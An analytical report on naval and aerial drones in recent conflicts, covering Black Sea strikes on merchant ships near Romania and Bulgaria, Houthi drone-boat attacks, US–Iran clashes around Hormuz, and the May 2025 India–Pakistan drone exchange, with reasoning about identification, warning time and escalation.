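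Russia thus openly says it attacks ships on their way to Ukraine and denies only the strikes near NATO countries. This makes its denial hard to believe, since the same trade passes through both areas. Denying only those strikes also shows that Russia cares where observers think it attacks, so it probably still wants to avoid a direct clash with NATO.

### Twelve nautical miles

A country's territorial waters extend up to 12 nautical miles from its coast and are legally part of its territory, although foreign ships may pass through. In the contiguous zone, up to 24 nautical miles out, the country can enforce its customs and immigration laws. Its exclusive economic zone can extend to 200 nautical miles and gives it rights over fish, oil and gas, but foreign ships may sail there as freely as on the high seas.

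An attack on a foreign ship inside Romania's 12-mile limit raises the question of whether NATO's Article 5 applies, while an attack in the country's economic zone is not an attack on Romanian territory. Of the nine strikes in October, Reuters counted one, on the Yara J, inside territorial waters and the other eight in the economic zones of Romania and Bulgaria.

The Khoryv sent its distress signal about one nautical mile outside the 12-mile limit. A ship doing ten knots covers that distance in six minutes. An attacker that wants to stay outside the limit can easily hit a ship inside it if the drone arrives late or spoofing has shifted its position. The NATO official's working assumption was that Russia was attacking merchant ships deliberately but did not necessarily intend to hit them in members' territorial waters. If so, the strike on the Yara J was deliberate, but Russia may not have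 meant it to happen inside the limit.

That reading became harder to defend on 13 November, when a drone destroyed a crane on the Larissa 1, a Palau-flagged cargo ship. The DeepDraft's *Drone Strike Damages LARISSA 1 in Romanian Waters* (2026) puts the ship 6.8 nautical miles from Sfântu Gheorghe, more than five miles inside the limit. Nobody was hurt, and two days later the attack had not been reliably attributed. If Russia sent the drone, it had already had a month to notice that its attacks were reaching Romanian waters.

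Foreign flags also weaken the case for a military response. Legally, a ship has the nationality of the country whose flag it flies. Apart from the Royad Mammadov, none of the nine flew a NATO member's flag. The Greek-owned, Liberian-flagged Contship Jet was carrying containers from Israel to Romania when it sank off Bulgaria. Several governments had a reason to protest, but none had suffered the kind of direct attack that creates heavy pressure to retaliate. This helps to contain a crisis, but it also lets an attacker kill sailors with little risk of a military response.

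### Drifting drones and sunken evidence

A naval drone that loses its link or engine can float for days with its warhead intact, much like a drifting mine, whereas a flying drone runs out of fuel and comes down within hours. The main current in the Black Sea runs anticlockwise around the coast, from Ukraine past Romania and Bulgaria toward Turkey. At 1 km/h, it would carry a disabled boat about 240 km in ten days.

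A mine-clearing naval task group formed by Turkey, Romania and Bulgaria found a drifting uncrewed craft on 22 July 2026. A source in Romania's defence sector told the Associated Press that crews had spent all summer collecting air and sea drone debris from the water and beaches. In August a naval drone approached Neptun Deep, an offshore project that should make Romania the European Union's largest gas producer in 2027. The reports don't establish whether anyone sent it there.

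If a drifting sea drone blew up beside a gas platform, investigators might learn who built it but not whether anyone meant it to go there. Its route would not help, because the current would have carried it the last part of the way. Builders could make such an explosion less likely by fitting a timer that disarms or sinks a boat after it loses contact. The SBU has advertised self-destruct systems for the Sea Baby, but mainly to prevent its capture, and a boat that self-destructs near a ship is also dangerous.

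Attacks at sea leave fewer witnesses and less wreckage than attacks on land. Off Bulgaria, the damaged hull and much of the weapon may lie on the seabed, and the people who saw the attack may have drowned. Patrol aircraft are therefore unusually valuable. The French crew spotted the boats about half an hour before they hit the Contship Jet, which gave all 18 people aboard time to leave and provided NATO with information about the attack.

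### NATO's response and the attacks of November

On 17 October Romanian jets shot down two recent-model Russian drones over Romania's territorial waters. Three days later NATO announced more patrol aircraft, radars and drones for the region, as The New Voice of Ukraine's *NATO to deploy additional planes and drones to Black Sea* (2026) reported. The alliance did not attack Russian launch sites or begin escorting merchant ships.

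Escorting ships would be difficult. The Romanian source said that his country's ships had no air defences against drones, so an escort might only add a target with a NATO crew aboard. Turkey also controls the passage of warships into the Black Sea under the 1936 Montreux Convention, which limits how many ships outside navies can send and how long they can stay. An escort could fire on a Russian drone with little risk of killing a Russian, but a drone that hit the escort could kill dozens of NATO sailors. Patrol aircraft can warn ships without putting themselves in a drone's path.

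Turkey tried to negotiate an end to the attacks. Its draft agreement covered all civilian merchant ships and would have sent Ukrainian traffic along the Romanian and Bulgarian coasts and Russian traffic along the Georgian and Turkish ones. Separate routes would make it easier to tell whose ship a drone had attacked. Ukraine reportedly had reservations about cargo with military uses, such as iron ore, and Russia rejected a narrow maritime ceasefire because it would give Kyiv a respite.

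Turkey's defence minister, Yaşar Güler, met his Romanian and Bulgarian colleagues in Sofia on 28 October, the day the Contship Jet sank. MarineLink's *Turkey Calls On Russia, Ukraine to Halt Attacks Black Sea vessels* (2026) describes his warning to Russia and Ukraine as Turkey's most direct intervention to date. He reserved the right to take legal action over attacks on Turkish ships.

MarineLink's *LPG Tanker Sinks Off Bulgarian Coast* (2026) reports that a ship carrying wheat sank on 16 November after at least one drone hit it. The next day the Gas Husky, a Greek-owned tanker carrying 3,400 tonnes of liquefied gas to the Romanian port of Midia, sent a distress signal about 50 nautical miles off Bulgaria. Rescuers saved all 19 of its Filipino crew.

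Bulgaria's defence ministry announced that the Gas Husky had sunk. Onalert's *Το NATO στα όριά του με τις επιθέσεις στη Μαύρη Θάλασσα* (2026) reported five days later that the ship's manager had confirmed the attack but not the loss, and that some accounts said the ship was still afloat and listing heavily. Officials had not confirmed what weapon was used, but BlackSeaNews relayed a report from the Bulgarian site Maritime.bg that naval and aerial drones had attacked together. The security firm Diaplous counted 18 attacks by 17 November, at least 15 of them since 5 October.

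On 6 December Russia's defence ministry said its forces had hit another cargo ship, in the port of Odesa, according to Sputnik's *Russia Hits Dry Cargo Ship With Military Equipment for Ukraine in Odessa* (2026). As with the earlier claims, the description of the cargo as military comes from the ministry itself.

### A decision more than a malfunction

Most of the danger at sea came from decisions to attack merchant ships. Russia and Ukraine both announced in 2023 that these ships might be targets, and both attacked them in large numbers in 2026. Ambrey attributed 38 attacks on ships to Russia in October, slightly more than the summer average of about 31 a month. The larger change was that some attacks now took place beside NATO countries, where much of Ukraine's trade had moved. A blockade that followed the ships there would produce the same pattern whatever guidance system the drones used.

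The weapons' lack of a crew matters more than their autonomy. A Russian warship off Cape Kaliakra would have been easy to identify and would have put Russian sailors at risk. An unmarked boat let Russia deny the attack, and NATO took a week to attribute it. A boat that someone steers by satellite all the way to the hull offers the same advantage. If somebody ordered the attack on the Khoryv, better software would not have saved the ship, but a truce covering merchant ships might have.

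Autonomy could still add a danger peculiar to the sea. Software can recognise a ship by its outline, but that doesn't show who owns the ship or where it is going. Suppose 20 ships are off the Romanian coast, eight bound for Ukraine and 12 for Romania. A drone that attacks the first ship its camera finds will pick one bound for Romania 60 per cent of the time. If spoofing also shifts the drone's search area by 10 km, the attack may happen inside Romania's territorial waters.

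The Contship Jet and the Gas Husky were both bound for Romanian ports, so they are the kind of ships such a drone would select. But an operator who mistook one ship for another would have hit the same ships, and so would a commander who had decided to threaten trade with Romania. NATO would need to respond differently in each case, and the evidence that could show which one occurred is probably on the seabed.

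## Naval drones in the Red Sea and the Gulf

The Houthis usually claimed their attacks in the Red Sea, so attribution was less of a problem there than off Romania and Bulgaria, where governments struggled to establish who had sent the weapons. Ships' crews in the Red Sea had more difficulty telling an explosive boat from a fishing boat in time to act. The same problem arose in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, when American forces destroyed small craft that Iran said belonged to fishermen and traders.

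### Fishing skiffs with warheads

Houthi naval drones are simpler than Ukraine's Maguras. Counter-IED Report's *Houthi USV WBIED attacks targeting merchant ships in the Red Sea, Yemen* summarises a video in which the Houthis presented one model, the Toufan-1, in June 2024. Either a person aboard or a remote operator can steer it. The Houthis claim a top speed of 35 knots (65 km/h) and a 150 kg warhead, but the real performance may be worse.

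Direct radio control from the shore works only at short range. If the operator's antenna is 50 metres up and the boat's is one metre above the water, the boat drops below the radio horizon at about 33 km. The Tutor, a Greek-owned bulk carrier, was 66 nautical miles (122 km) from the port of Hodeidah when a Houthi boat hit it on 12 June 2024. The operator must have used a satellite link, a relay, a very high antenna or a radio on another boat, unless the drone steered itself at the end, and public accounts don't establish which.

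*Houthi’s Blowfish*, an analysis by the naval writer H. I. Sutton, identifies the drone boat as a converted fishing skiff, five to seven metres long and of a type common in the area. It apparently carried mannequins. TWZ's *First Look At Houthi Kamikaze Drone Boat That Struck Cargo Ship* describes a video in which the cargo ship's guards are perplexed as the boat approaches. A lookout would naturally assume that a boat with people aboard is not a bomb, and the mannequins exploit that assumption. They also endanger real fishermen, because a guard who knows the trick can no longer treat visible people as a sign that a boat is harmless.

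The skiff hit the Tutor's stern, and the captain lost control of the ship. An "unknown airborne projectile" then struck the ship, according to a British naval warning in ABC News' *Yemen's Houthi rebels launch boat-borne bomb attack against Greek-owned ship*. The Houthis claimed to have used aerial drones and ballistic missiles as well as the boat. Combining them makes military sense because a ship without engine power is much easier to hit with a weapon that flies to fixed coordinates.

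The Houthis had been attempting naval drone attacks since late 2023, but TWZ counts the strike on the M/V Tutor as the first in the campaign to hit a ship. CENTCOM's *Update on M/V Tutor and M/V Verbena* (2024) reported severe flooding in the Tutor's engine room and one missing sailor. An American warship rescued the rest of the crew. The Tutor sank about a week after the attack, according to ABC News' *Ship attacked by Yemen's Houthi rebels in fatal assault sinks*.

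### The Magic Seas and the Eternity C

On 6 July 2025 the Houthis attacked the bulk carrier Magic Seas, which was carrying fertiliser and steel from China to Turkey. The Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC 2025), which a coalition of navies uses to advise merchant ships, logged the crew's reports.

| Time (UTC) | Report from the company |
|---|---|
| 11:25 | Four or five small craft attack; guards exchange fire with them; a rocket-propelled grenade damages the bridge |
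| 12:48 | Seven or eight small craft are attacking |
| 14:01 | One missile and two naval drones have hit the ship; guards have stopped two more naval drones |
| 14:49 | Fire in the cargo hold and flooding in the engine room; the crew prepares to leave |
| 15:41 | The crew abandons ship, and a passing merchant vessel picks them up |

Nobody was hurt. The guards stopped two of the drones about 100 metres from the hull, according to Riviera's *Houthis resume strikes on commercial shipping in prolonged attack on bulker*. At 35 knots, a boat covers that distance in less than six seconds.

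Naval drones and a missile disabled the Magic Seas, but Houthi fighters probably sank it with limpet mines, which are explosives attached to a hull by hand. The Washington Institute's *Lethal Attacks Show Strengthened Houthi Control over Red Sea Transit* describes a Houthi video of fighters boarding the ship, which later sank after several explosions just below the waterline.

People evidently chose the target too, presumably after checking where its owner's ships had been. JMIC found that the Magic Seas and other ships with the same owner had visited Israel.

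The next day small craft attacked the Eternity C, which was sailing empty from Somalia to Saudi Arabia. It was not broadcasting its identity and position, according to a second note from JMIC (2025), so switching off the transmitter did not protect it. The ship lost propulsion and sank on 8 or 9 July. The information centre of the European Union's naval mission off Somalia gives both dates (MSCIO, 2025). At least four people aboard died. The Houthis said they had used an uncrewed boat and missiles, but a JMIC (2025) summary lists only small craft, gunfire and rocket-propelled grenades.

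Foreign navies had already tried escorts and bombing. Mishcon de Reya's *Shipping under siege* describes American-led escorts from December 2023, a European mission that may defend ships but not attack the Houthis, and American and British strikes on launchers, radars and drone bases between March and May 2025. Lloyd's List's *Naval forces issue explosion warning following Houthi attack* reports that the Magic Seas was the Houthis' first target since December 2024. The Houthis had therefore paused their campaign but kept the weapons and the intent to resume it. In July merchant ships did the rescue work that an American warship had done for the Tutor. The European mission warned other vessels to stay away from the abandoned Magic Seas.

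### Iran's seizures of American drones in 2022

Uncrewed vessels can also be targets. Iranian ships seized three American Saildrone Explorers within four days in 2022, when the two countries were not at war. The Saildrones, small surveillance craft that can operate by themselves for months, carried cameras and sensors but no weapons.

Late on 29 August 2022, the US Navy noticed a support ship of Iran's Revolutionary Guards towing one of its unmanned vessels in the Gulf. An American patrol ship and a helicopter went to the scene, and about four hours later the Iranians released the tow line, according to NAVCENT's *U.S. Navy Foils Iranian Attempt to Capture Unmanned Vessel in Arabian Gulf* (2022).

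On 1 September the frigate Jamaran, from Iran's regular navy, lifted two more drones out of the Red Sea. The crew covered them with a tarpaulin, according to the United States Institute of Peace. Two American destroyers launched helicopters and talked to the frigate by radio. U.S. Naval Forces Central Command's *U.S. Navy Statement on Iranian Incident in Red Sea* (2022) says the Iranians released the drones at 8 a.m. the next day, 18 hours after taking them. Iranian television showed sailors pushing them over the side, according to Janes.

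Iran said the drones were a hazard to shipping and that the Americans had ignored repeated warnings, according to The Maritime Executive's *Iran Seizes and Later Releases Two U.S. Navy Unmanned Surface Vessels*. The US Navy replied that the drones had been at least four nautical miles from the nearest shipping lane and had operated in the area for more than 200 days without incident.

The drones were easy to seize because they had no crew to steer away or fight back. The Jamaran's sailors therefore risked very little, without the danger of a gunfight that comes with boarding a crewed patrol boat. The lack of a crew also made the drones easier to return. Iran had no prisoners to interrogate or bargain with, and the American commanders could wait overnight because they had no sailors to rescue. Iran's claim that the drones were a hazard to shipping also let it return them without admitting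 a mistake.

Seizures of crewed boats can also end peacefully. Iran held ten American sailors for less than a day in January 2016, though it held 15 British sailors and marines for almost two weeks in 2007. The two destroyers alongside the Jamaran and the low value of the drones it had seized probably mattered as much to the outcome as the drones' lack of crew.

### Fighting over drones in September 2026

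By September 2026 the United States and Iran had been at war for six months, and lost drones were no longer quietly returned. *Iran claims strike on US navy drone, US says it's 'total lie'* (Rennolds and Barabas, 2026) reported a disputed attack on 6 September. Two days later the Revolutionary Guards said they had captured an American underwater drone at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz (Ali and Brock, *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). The Americans said it was an older model that had malfunctioned and held no sensitive data (The Maritime Executive, *IRGC Captures U.S. Drone Sub in Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). The Guards then claimed to have hit a Saildrone, which *US Navy's USV hit in Strait of Hormuz, Iran reports* (Naval Today, 2026) identifies by its hull number, 5838.

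The most serious case followed within days. Toropin (2026), in *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats*, reported that American forces had fired on two boats whose crews were trying to take a Saildrone. Iranian state media said that two fishing boats had been attacked and that several fishermen were missing.

If both accounts describe the same event, American forces fired on people to keep a drone, even though it had no crew at risk and the military calls its technology commercially available and not sensitive. In 2022, by contrast, the US Navy let the Jamaran hold two Saildrones overnight.

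### Naval drones as weapons around Hormuz

Naval drones joined the attacks on shipping almost as soon as the war began. On 1 March one hit the tanker MKD Vyom off Oman and killed a crew member, as gCaptain reported. The British navy's office for merchant shipping, UKMTO (2026), first relayed a report of an "unknown projectile" and later corrected this to an uncrewed boat. The crew had evidently not recognised the weapon.

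The captain of another tanker heard an explosion off Kuwait that month and then saw a small boat speeding away, according to Nation Thailand's *Iran attacks oil tanker in the Persian Gulf*. The boat had not blown up, so it may have carried people who had attached a charge or were guiding a different weapon.

The United States used explosive boats too. On 12 July three Corsairs hit a maintenance facility at the Bandar Abbas naval base, the first American use of naval drones in combat, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026). A Corsair can carry about 450 kg for 1,000 nautical miles. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that in June a Corsair helped rescue two airmen from a downed helicopter. An observer therefore could not tell from the shape of an approaching Corsair whether it was on a rescue mission or an attack.

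Iran later tried to lay mines with uncrewed boats, according to CENTCOM, which says its aircraft destroyed one in late November and another on 3 December. Political scientist Eric Lob told Newsweek that such boats let Iran lay mines with less danger to its sailors (*Iran's Emerging Drone Navy Could Cost the US Dearly*, 2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards say ships have struck mines outside the routes Iran authorises. Schuler notes in *U.S. Destroys Second Iranian Mine-Laying Drone as Hormuz Threat Persists* (2026) that nobody has independently substantiated those claims and that the two strikes on the boats don't prove Iran has laid new mines. Xinhua's *U.S. forces destroy 2nd Iranian sea drone suspected of laying mines* (2026) reported that on 4 December the Guards again declared that they controlled the Strait of Hormuz and threatened heavy losses for ships that broke their rules.

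In the November case, American forces had watched the Guards launch the boat, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US military says it destroyed Iranian drone boat trying to lay mines*. Watching the launch identifies a boat much more reliably than a lookout's judgement of its outline, because it shows where the boat came from and who sent it. But it requires a sensor overhead at the right moment, which a merchant captain doesn't have. In August, two tankers in Omani waters had only indirect signs of a threat. JMIC (2026) reports that one turned back after hearing a distant explosion and receiving radio threats from callers claiming to be the Guards' navy. The other reported warning shots and a blast about 1.5 nautical miles away.

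### Boats that may have been civilian

The United States and Iran disagreed about who was aboard several of the small craft that American forces hit. Iran also reported other attacks that the United States did not confirm.

| Date in 2026 | American account | Iranian account |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May | Helicopters hit six Revolutionary Guard speedboats | Two civilian cargo boats hit, five people killed |
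| Mid-September | Two boats destroyed while trying to take a Saildrone | Two fishing boats attacked, several fishermen missing |
| 31 October | None reported | Drone attack on two fishing boats, two people injured |
| 29 November | Not acknowledged that day | Drone hit a fishing boat, two people in hospital, one missing |

The New Region's *IRGC media says US targeted civilian boats in Hormuz* (2026) gives both versions of events in May, and Xinhua's *Iranian media* (2026) adds the Iranian claim that the cargo boats were sailing from Oman. The October report, in Xinhua's *2 fishermen injured in U.S. drone attack on fishing boats* (2026), comes from the semi-official Fars agency. Arab Times' *Iran claims US drone struck fishing boat off southern coast* (2026) identifies the man missing in November as the boat's owner.

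The public evidence doesn't establish that American forces misidentified any of these boats. Iran gains from presenting its losses as civilian, and the Guards could use a cargo boat or a fishing boat for military work. But the Americans were looking for small craft in waters full of fishermen, sometimes in the dark, so at least one mistaken attack on a civilian boat is quite plausible. The November attack happened at about 3:30 a.m., on the day an Iranian ambassador said Tehran was considering mediators' proposals, according to FleetLeaks' *US Drone Strikes Fishing Boat Off Iran's Hormozgan Province* (2026). CENTCOM destroyed the first mine-laying drone around the same time, though no known evidence links the two events.

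A clash in May shows how misidentifying a boat could lead to wider fighting. During a ceasefire, American forces sank two boats that they said were laying mines. Iran fired missiles at American aircraft, and the Americans then attacked missile launchers near Bandar Abbas, according to US officials in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Hits Iranian Boats, Missile Sites; Iran Claims Drone Shootdown*. If the boats were laying mines, Iran started the exchange deliberately. Otherwise, a misidentification led in two steps to strikes on the Iranian mainland.

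### Two minutes to decide

At 35 knots a boat covers 18 metres a second. If a warship's lookout spots one 2,160 metres away and heading for the ship, the crew has 120 seconds before impact. The gunners need to open fire by the time the boat is 600 metres away to have about 20 seconds of shooting before it gets dangerously close. That leaves the commander (2,160 − 600) / 18 ≈ 87 seconds to find out what it is.

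A ship moving directly away from the boat at 14 knots cuts the closing speed to 21 knots, so the boat takes 200 seconds to reach it instead of 120, although a large merchant ship might spend most of that time turning.

The best use of the available time is to warn the boat, because a harmless boat is more likely than an attacker to turn away. Suppose 2 per cent of boats approaching this way are attackers, and each warning (a siren, a flare or a shot into the water) takes 30 seconds, including the wait for a reaction. Also assume that 90 per cent of harmless boats respond by turning away, while 95 per cent of attackers keep coming.

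| Per 1,000 approaching boats | Attackers still coming | Harmless boats still coming | Share that are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| After one warning | 19 | 98 | 16% |
| After two | 18 | 10 | 65% |
| After three | 17 | 1 | 95% |

A commander has time for only two warnings in 87 seconds. One who then fires at every boat still approaching will be wrong roughly a third of the time.

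Automated identification could allow time for the third warning. If software monitoring the ship's cameras and radar flags the boat at 5 km, the commander has (5,000 − 600) / 18 = 244 seconds, enough for eight warnings. The software could also track many boats at once. Riviera's account of the Magic Seas describes eight skiffs and four naval drones, and a crew with 87 seconds to assess 12 craft has about seven seconds for each.

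The gain disappears if the commander treats the software's early alarm as permission to fire early. At 5 km, before any warning, 98 per cent of the boats in this example are harmless. Software that looks for people aboard would also take the mannequins used in the Tutor attack for people, and might take a boat for a drone if its crew were asleep under an awning. The software can also fail without anyone noticing, as the identification equipment on the Gettysburg did. The warnings are not fully independent, since a fisherman who can't hear one siren over his engine may miss the next one too, so a flare or searchlight is a better second warning than another siren.

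A reasonable rule is for the ship to take protective measures at once but hold fire until the boat has ignored at least two different warnings or reached the last safe distance for shooting. The ship can turn, speed up and move people away from the exposed side immediately, since none of this would harm a fisherman. At 600 metres the commander still has to decide whether to fire. In wartime, with hundreds of sailors aboard, firing at a boat that is 65 per cent likely to be a bomb is defensible. As with air-defence alarms, the same two ignored warnings would be much weaker evidence of an attack in a crisis before any fighting, because attackers are rarer then.

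An attacker can also shorten the warning time by drifting among fishing boats and accelerating only at the end. A Toufan-1 covers 500 metres in 28 seconds, which is too little time for even one warning. Better recognition software won't solve this if the drone looks and moves like the boats around it until it accelerates. Keeping fishing boats a published minimum distance from warships would help more, because local crews would know the limit and crossing it would be some evidence of hostile intent.

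## India and Pakistan, May 2025

For four days in May 2025, India and Pakistan attacked each other with artillery, missiles and, by their own counts, hundreds of drones. Both have nuclear weapons, and neither had used drones against the other on this scale before. People ordered the attacks, and there is no public evidence that a malfunction changed the course of the crisis. Analysts disagree about whether the drones kept the fighting limited or helped escalate it.

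### Three nights of drones

On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 people, nearly all of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it linked to militant groups. It used missiles, glide bombs, artillery and some drones, and no Indian pilot is known to have crossed the border. Pakistan said the strikes killed 40 civilians, and India said they killed more than 100 terrorists. Pakistan also claimed to have shot down six Indian jets. *Four Days in May* (2025), an independent reconstruction by the political scientist Christopher Clary for the Stimson Center, presents evidence for up to four.

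The drone exchange began that evening. According to the Press Information Bureau's *PAKISTAN’S BID TO ESCALATE NEGATED* (2025), an Indian defence ministry statement, Pakistan attacked 15 places overnight and India responded in the morning by targeting air-defence radars "in the same domain with same intensity". Pakistan denied attacking, so it presented the Indian drones as new aggression. According to Dawn's *25 Israeli-made drones used by India in attempt to attack Pakistan* (2025), Pakistan's military spokesman said India had "lost the plot".

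The next night, India counted 300 to 400 Pakistani drones at 36 places, from Leh in the Himalayas to Sir Creek on the Arabian Sea. India thought the drones were probably meant to test its air defences and gather intelligence (Embassy of India, Rabat, *Transcript of Special briefing on OPERATION SINDOOR (May 09, 2025)*, 2025). On the last night, both sides also used missiles. India acknowledged limited damage at four air bases (Embassy of India, Hanoi, *Transcript of Special briefing on OPERATION SINDOOR (May 10, 2025)*, 2025), while Pakistan claimed to have hit 26 targets and caused major damage (The Express Tribune, *Pakistan Army announces conclusion of Operation Bunyanum Marsoos*, 2025).

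| When | India's account | Pakistan's account | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night of 7–8 May | Pakistani drones and missiles attack 15 places | No Pakistani attack | Indian air defences fired; no clear damage |
| Morning of 8 May | Indian drones attack radars and neutralise a system at Lahore | Pakistan downs 25 Harops; another damages equipment near Lahore and injures four soldiers | Video and wreckage confirm the attack |
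| Night of 8–9 May | 300–400 Pakistani drones at 36 places; an Indian drone destroys a radar | No Pakistani attack; Pakistan downs 48 Indian drones | Indian air defences fired; few records of the Indian strikes |
| Night of 9–10 May | Limited damage in India; Indian missiles hit Pakistani bases | Pakistan hits 26 targets | Clear damage at Pakistani bases, almost none in India |

### Claims that cannot be reconciled

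Pakistan's spokesman called reports of its drone attacks "false and laughable", according to Aaj English TV. The denial is hard to believe, because videos and eyewitness accounts show Indian guns and missiles firing on both nights. Pakistani sources also later told Reuters which drones they had used, and one source disputed only that India had shot down large numbers of them on 8 May, according to StratNews Global's *India-Pakistan Drone Skirmishes Signal New Era In Regional Military Rivalry*. But Clary found no photographs of drone wreckage in India from the mornings of 8 and 9 May, so estimates of the raids' size depend largely on India's claims.

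India's figures also don't show what happened to at least 230 of the drones it counted. Outlook Business' *Operation Sindoor 2.0* reported that guns shot down about 50 drones on the second night and that jamming and similar measures stopped about 20. The rest may have flown home or crashed, or Indian radars may have counted some drones twice. An Indian border force later claimed 413 drones in the state of Rajasthan alone, a number that The Diplomat's *The First India-Pakistan Drone War* (2025) calls unrealistic.

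Pakistan claimed to have shot down 77 Indian drones by the evening of 9 May, 29 by the previous evening and 48 since (Dawn's *Pakistan has shot down 77 Indian drones so far* (2025)). Its military spokesman said all 77 were Israeli-made and that none had returned to India (Dawn's *DG ISPR says 77 Indian drones have been shot down* (2025)). The lack of returns is weak evidence that Pakistan shot them down, since a loitering munition that hits its target doesn't return either. A retired Pakistani officer told The New Arab that India had a little over 100 Harops, an Israeli loitering munition. If so, 77 would have been most of its stock, so the count probably includes other types.

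### How the Harpy and the Harop find a radar

India attacked Pakistan's radars mainly with two Israeli loitering munitions, the Harpy and the newer Harop. A radar must transmit to detect anything, and the Harpy homes in on those transmissions. Before launch, its crew sets a search area and loads a list of radar signals, which differ in frequency and in the length and spacing of their pulses. The drone circles the area until it receives a signal on the list, then turns toward the source and dives into it.

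Nobody approves the particular radar a Harpy attacks, so the Harpy selects its target autonomously. Weapons have been able to do this for more than 30 years. The Harpy's targeting is much narrower than that of a camera program that looks for trucks. Cars and houses don't emit radar pulses, so a Harpy won't target them. But it can't detect people standing next to the radar, and it may dive on a decoy. It also can't distinguish a radar with a special role, such as warning of an attack on nuclear forces, from others of the same type.

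The Harop has a camera and a data link that let an operator choose a target and break off the attack. It can also home in on radar signals by itself. Public accounts don't include which method India used on each flight, so it is unknown whether a person or software chose the equipment near Lahore as a target.

Crews can defend themselves by keeping their radars off. According to The Diplomat, Pakistan did not fire missiles from its air-defence sites at the drones, because doing so would have revealed where the sites were. It used jamming and anti-aircraft guns instead, and set up decoy radars to attract the Harops. A Pakistani source told Reuters that crews also waited until the drones neared the end of their flight and dropped below 3,000 feet (about 900 metres).

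The direct results were modest. If Pakistan really shot down 77 drones and India disabled two radars or air-defence systems, India used about 40 drones for each success, though some were decoys or had other targets. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis* considers the return almost negligible and expects both countries to rely on faster radar-homing missiles next time. This assessment may underrate the drones, because a radar is of little use if its crew is afraid to switch it on.

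### Why a radar is a provocative target

Suppose a radar near the border can detect a high-flying missile 250 km away, and the missile travels 1 km a second. The people beside the radar have 250 seconds to react. If a drone destroys that radar and the next radar is 150 km further back, they have only 100 seconds. The government can't tell from the wreckage whether the attacker wanted to punish it or to open a path for missiles.

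In Schelling's terms, losing radars raises *h*, the gain from a surprise attack. It also gives the defender a reason to use its aircraft and missiles before it loses them. In *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* (Brookings, 2025), the former American official Joshua White warns that a military may misread a limited strike on its air defences as preparation for a larger one, and that Pakistan may respond by mobilising earlier in the next crisis.

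India left Pakistan's air defences alone on 7 May, apparently because it understood that attacking them could escalate the conflict. Ladwig (2026), in *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor*, argues that this helped India control escalation but exposed its aircraft. A day later, India attacked the air defences with weapons that put no pilot at risk.

India called its reply proportionate because both sides had used drones. Pakistan had good reason to judge the reply by its targets, because using a drone to disable a radar at Lahore, Pakistan's second-largest city, differs from using one to scout the defences of a small Indian town. Drones also reached Karachi, the largest city. India may have escalated inadvertently, without foreseeing how much more serious the strikes would look to Pakistan.

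On 10 May, India launched a larger attack, using Harops and decoy drones alongside cruise missiles. According to The Wire, a Swiss study by the military historian Adrien Fontanellaz concludes that India had by then won air superiority over much of Pakistan. *Analysing the Misreading of Operational Outcomes* (Bilal, 2026), a rebuttal from a Pakistani think tank, calls the study selective and notes that Fontanellaz admits the damage is hard to verify. Even if the radar strikes cleared the way for the missile attack, India may not have planned that attack when it ordered them, but a Pakistani officer who feared on 8 May that a larger attack was coming would still have been right.

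### The missile strikes of 10 May

| Indian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 May, about 21:30 | US Vice President J.D. Vance phones India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, to warn of a dramatic escalation |
| 10 May, after midnight | India intercepts something near Sirsa, possibly a Pakistani ballistic missile |
| From 01:40 | High-speed missiles attack air bases in Indian Punjab, according to India |
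| About 02:15 | Pakistan alleges that India has fired six missiles, which fell in India; no evidence supports this |
| About 03:00 | India strikes Nur Khan air base, near Pakistan's capital |
| 15:30 | Officers agree on a ceasefire by hotline |

India struck at least ten other sites that night. Pakistan's foreign minister told Reuters that the attack on Nur Khan "left us with no option but to retaliate", BusinessWorld reported. But if India's times are right, Pakistani missiles were in the air more than an hour before that attack. Pakistan may have launched a few missiles first and its main operation afterwards, or one of the accounts may be wrong. Clary doubts that either side could have been sure whose turn it was to strike.

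Nur Khan air base is just over a mile from the headquarters of Pakistan's nuclear planners. Clary told Reuters that Pakistan may have seen the strike there as more dangerous than India intended. However, India used a missile that people had aimed at the base, not a drone.

### Limited step or step upward

Ladwig told Reuters that both governments appeared to see drones as a way to apply pressure and show resolve without risking pilots or provoking large-scale escalation. Basrur (2025), in *The Use of Drones Marks a New Phase in India-Pakistan Hostilities*, also treats drones as the least escalatory option, though with a risk of miscalculation.

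The first two nights fit this view fairly well. India had opened with cruise missiles, which carried more firepower than the drones that followed. By 8 May, Pakistan had reported three civilians killed in the Indian drone attacks, while firing in Kashmir killed more than 50 people over the four days. White notes that neither military reacted to the nightly drones with extreme alarm.

The opposing argument is that drones widened the war and made its limits harder to see. In his later study, Ladwig calls them "a prominent escalatory channel" that blurred the lines between reconnaissance, harassment and attack and left less time for decisions. This is compatible with his earlier comment because that comment described what the governments hoped to achieve. The Diplomat (2025) also reports that analysts warned that treating drones as less escalatory is risky between two nuclear powers.

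The timeline supports the claim that the conflict widened. India struck nine places on 7 May. Two nights later it reported drones at 36 places on its own side, and Business Recorder listed at least 20 places where Pakistan said it had shot drones down. India's opening strikes had avoided Pakistani military sites, but its drones then attacked them.

It is harder to show that drones hastened the missile strikes. The best evidence is an Indian air marshal's statement that "relentless attacks" by Pakistani drones had persuaded India to strike "where it would hurt". He was justifying his own side's escalation, but the explanation is plausible. However, Pakistan might have used missiles on the first night without drones, in which case the drones delayed the missile exchange by two days.

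The two governments also disagree about when Pakistan first fired missiles. India says it fired some on the first night, which would mean that drones were never a separate stage. Clary thinks Pakistan may not have used ballistic missiles before the evening of 9 May. Some of the debris that Indian media took for Pakistani missiles looked more like India's own air-defence missiles, a confusion similar to the one over the house at Wyryki.

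Overall, the drone attacks seem to have involved limited force but escalated the conflict in where and what each side attacked. They also failed to satisfy the demand for retaliation. Pakistan's denial made this worse, because a government can't claim to have avenged an attack while insisting it has done nothing. On 8 May, some members of Pakistan's elite complained privately that their country should already have hit back, although according to Indian accounts it had.

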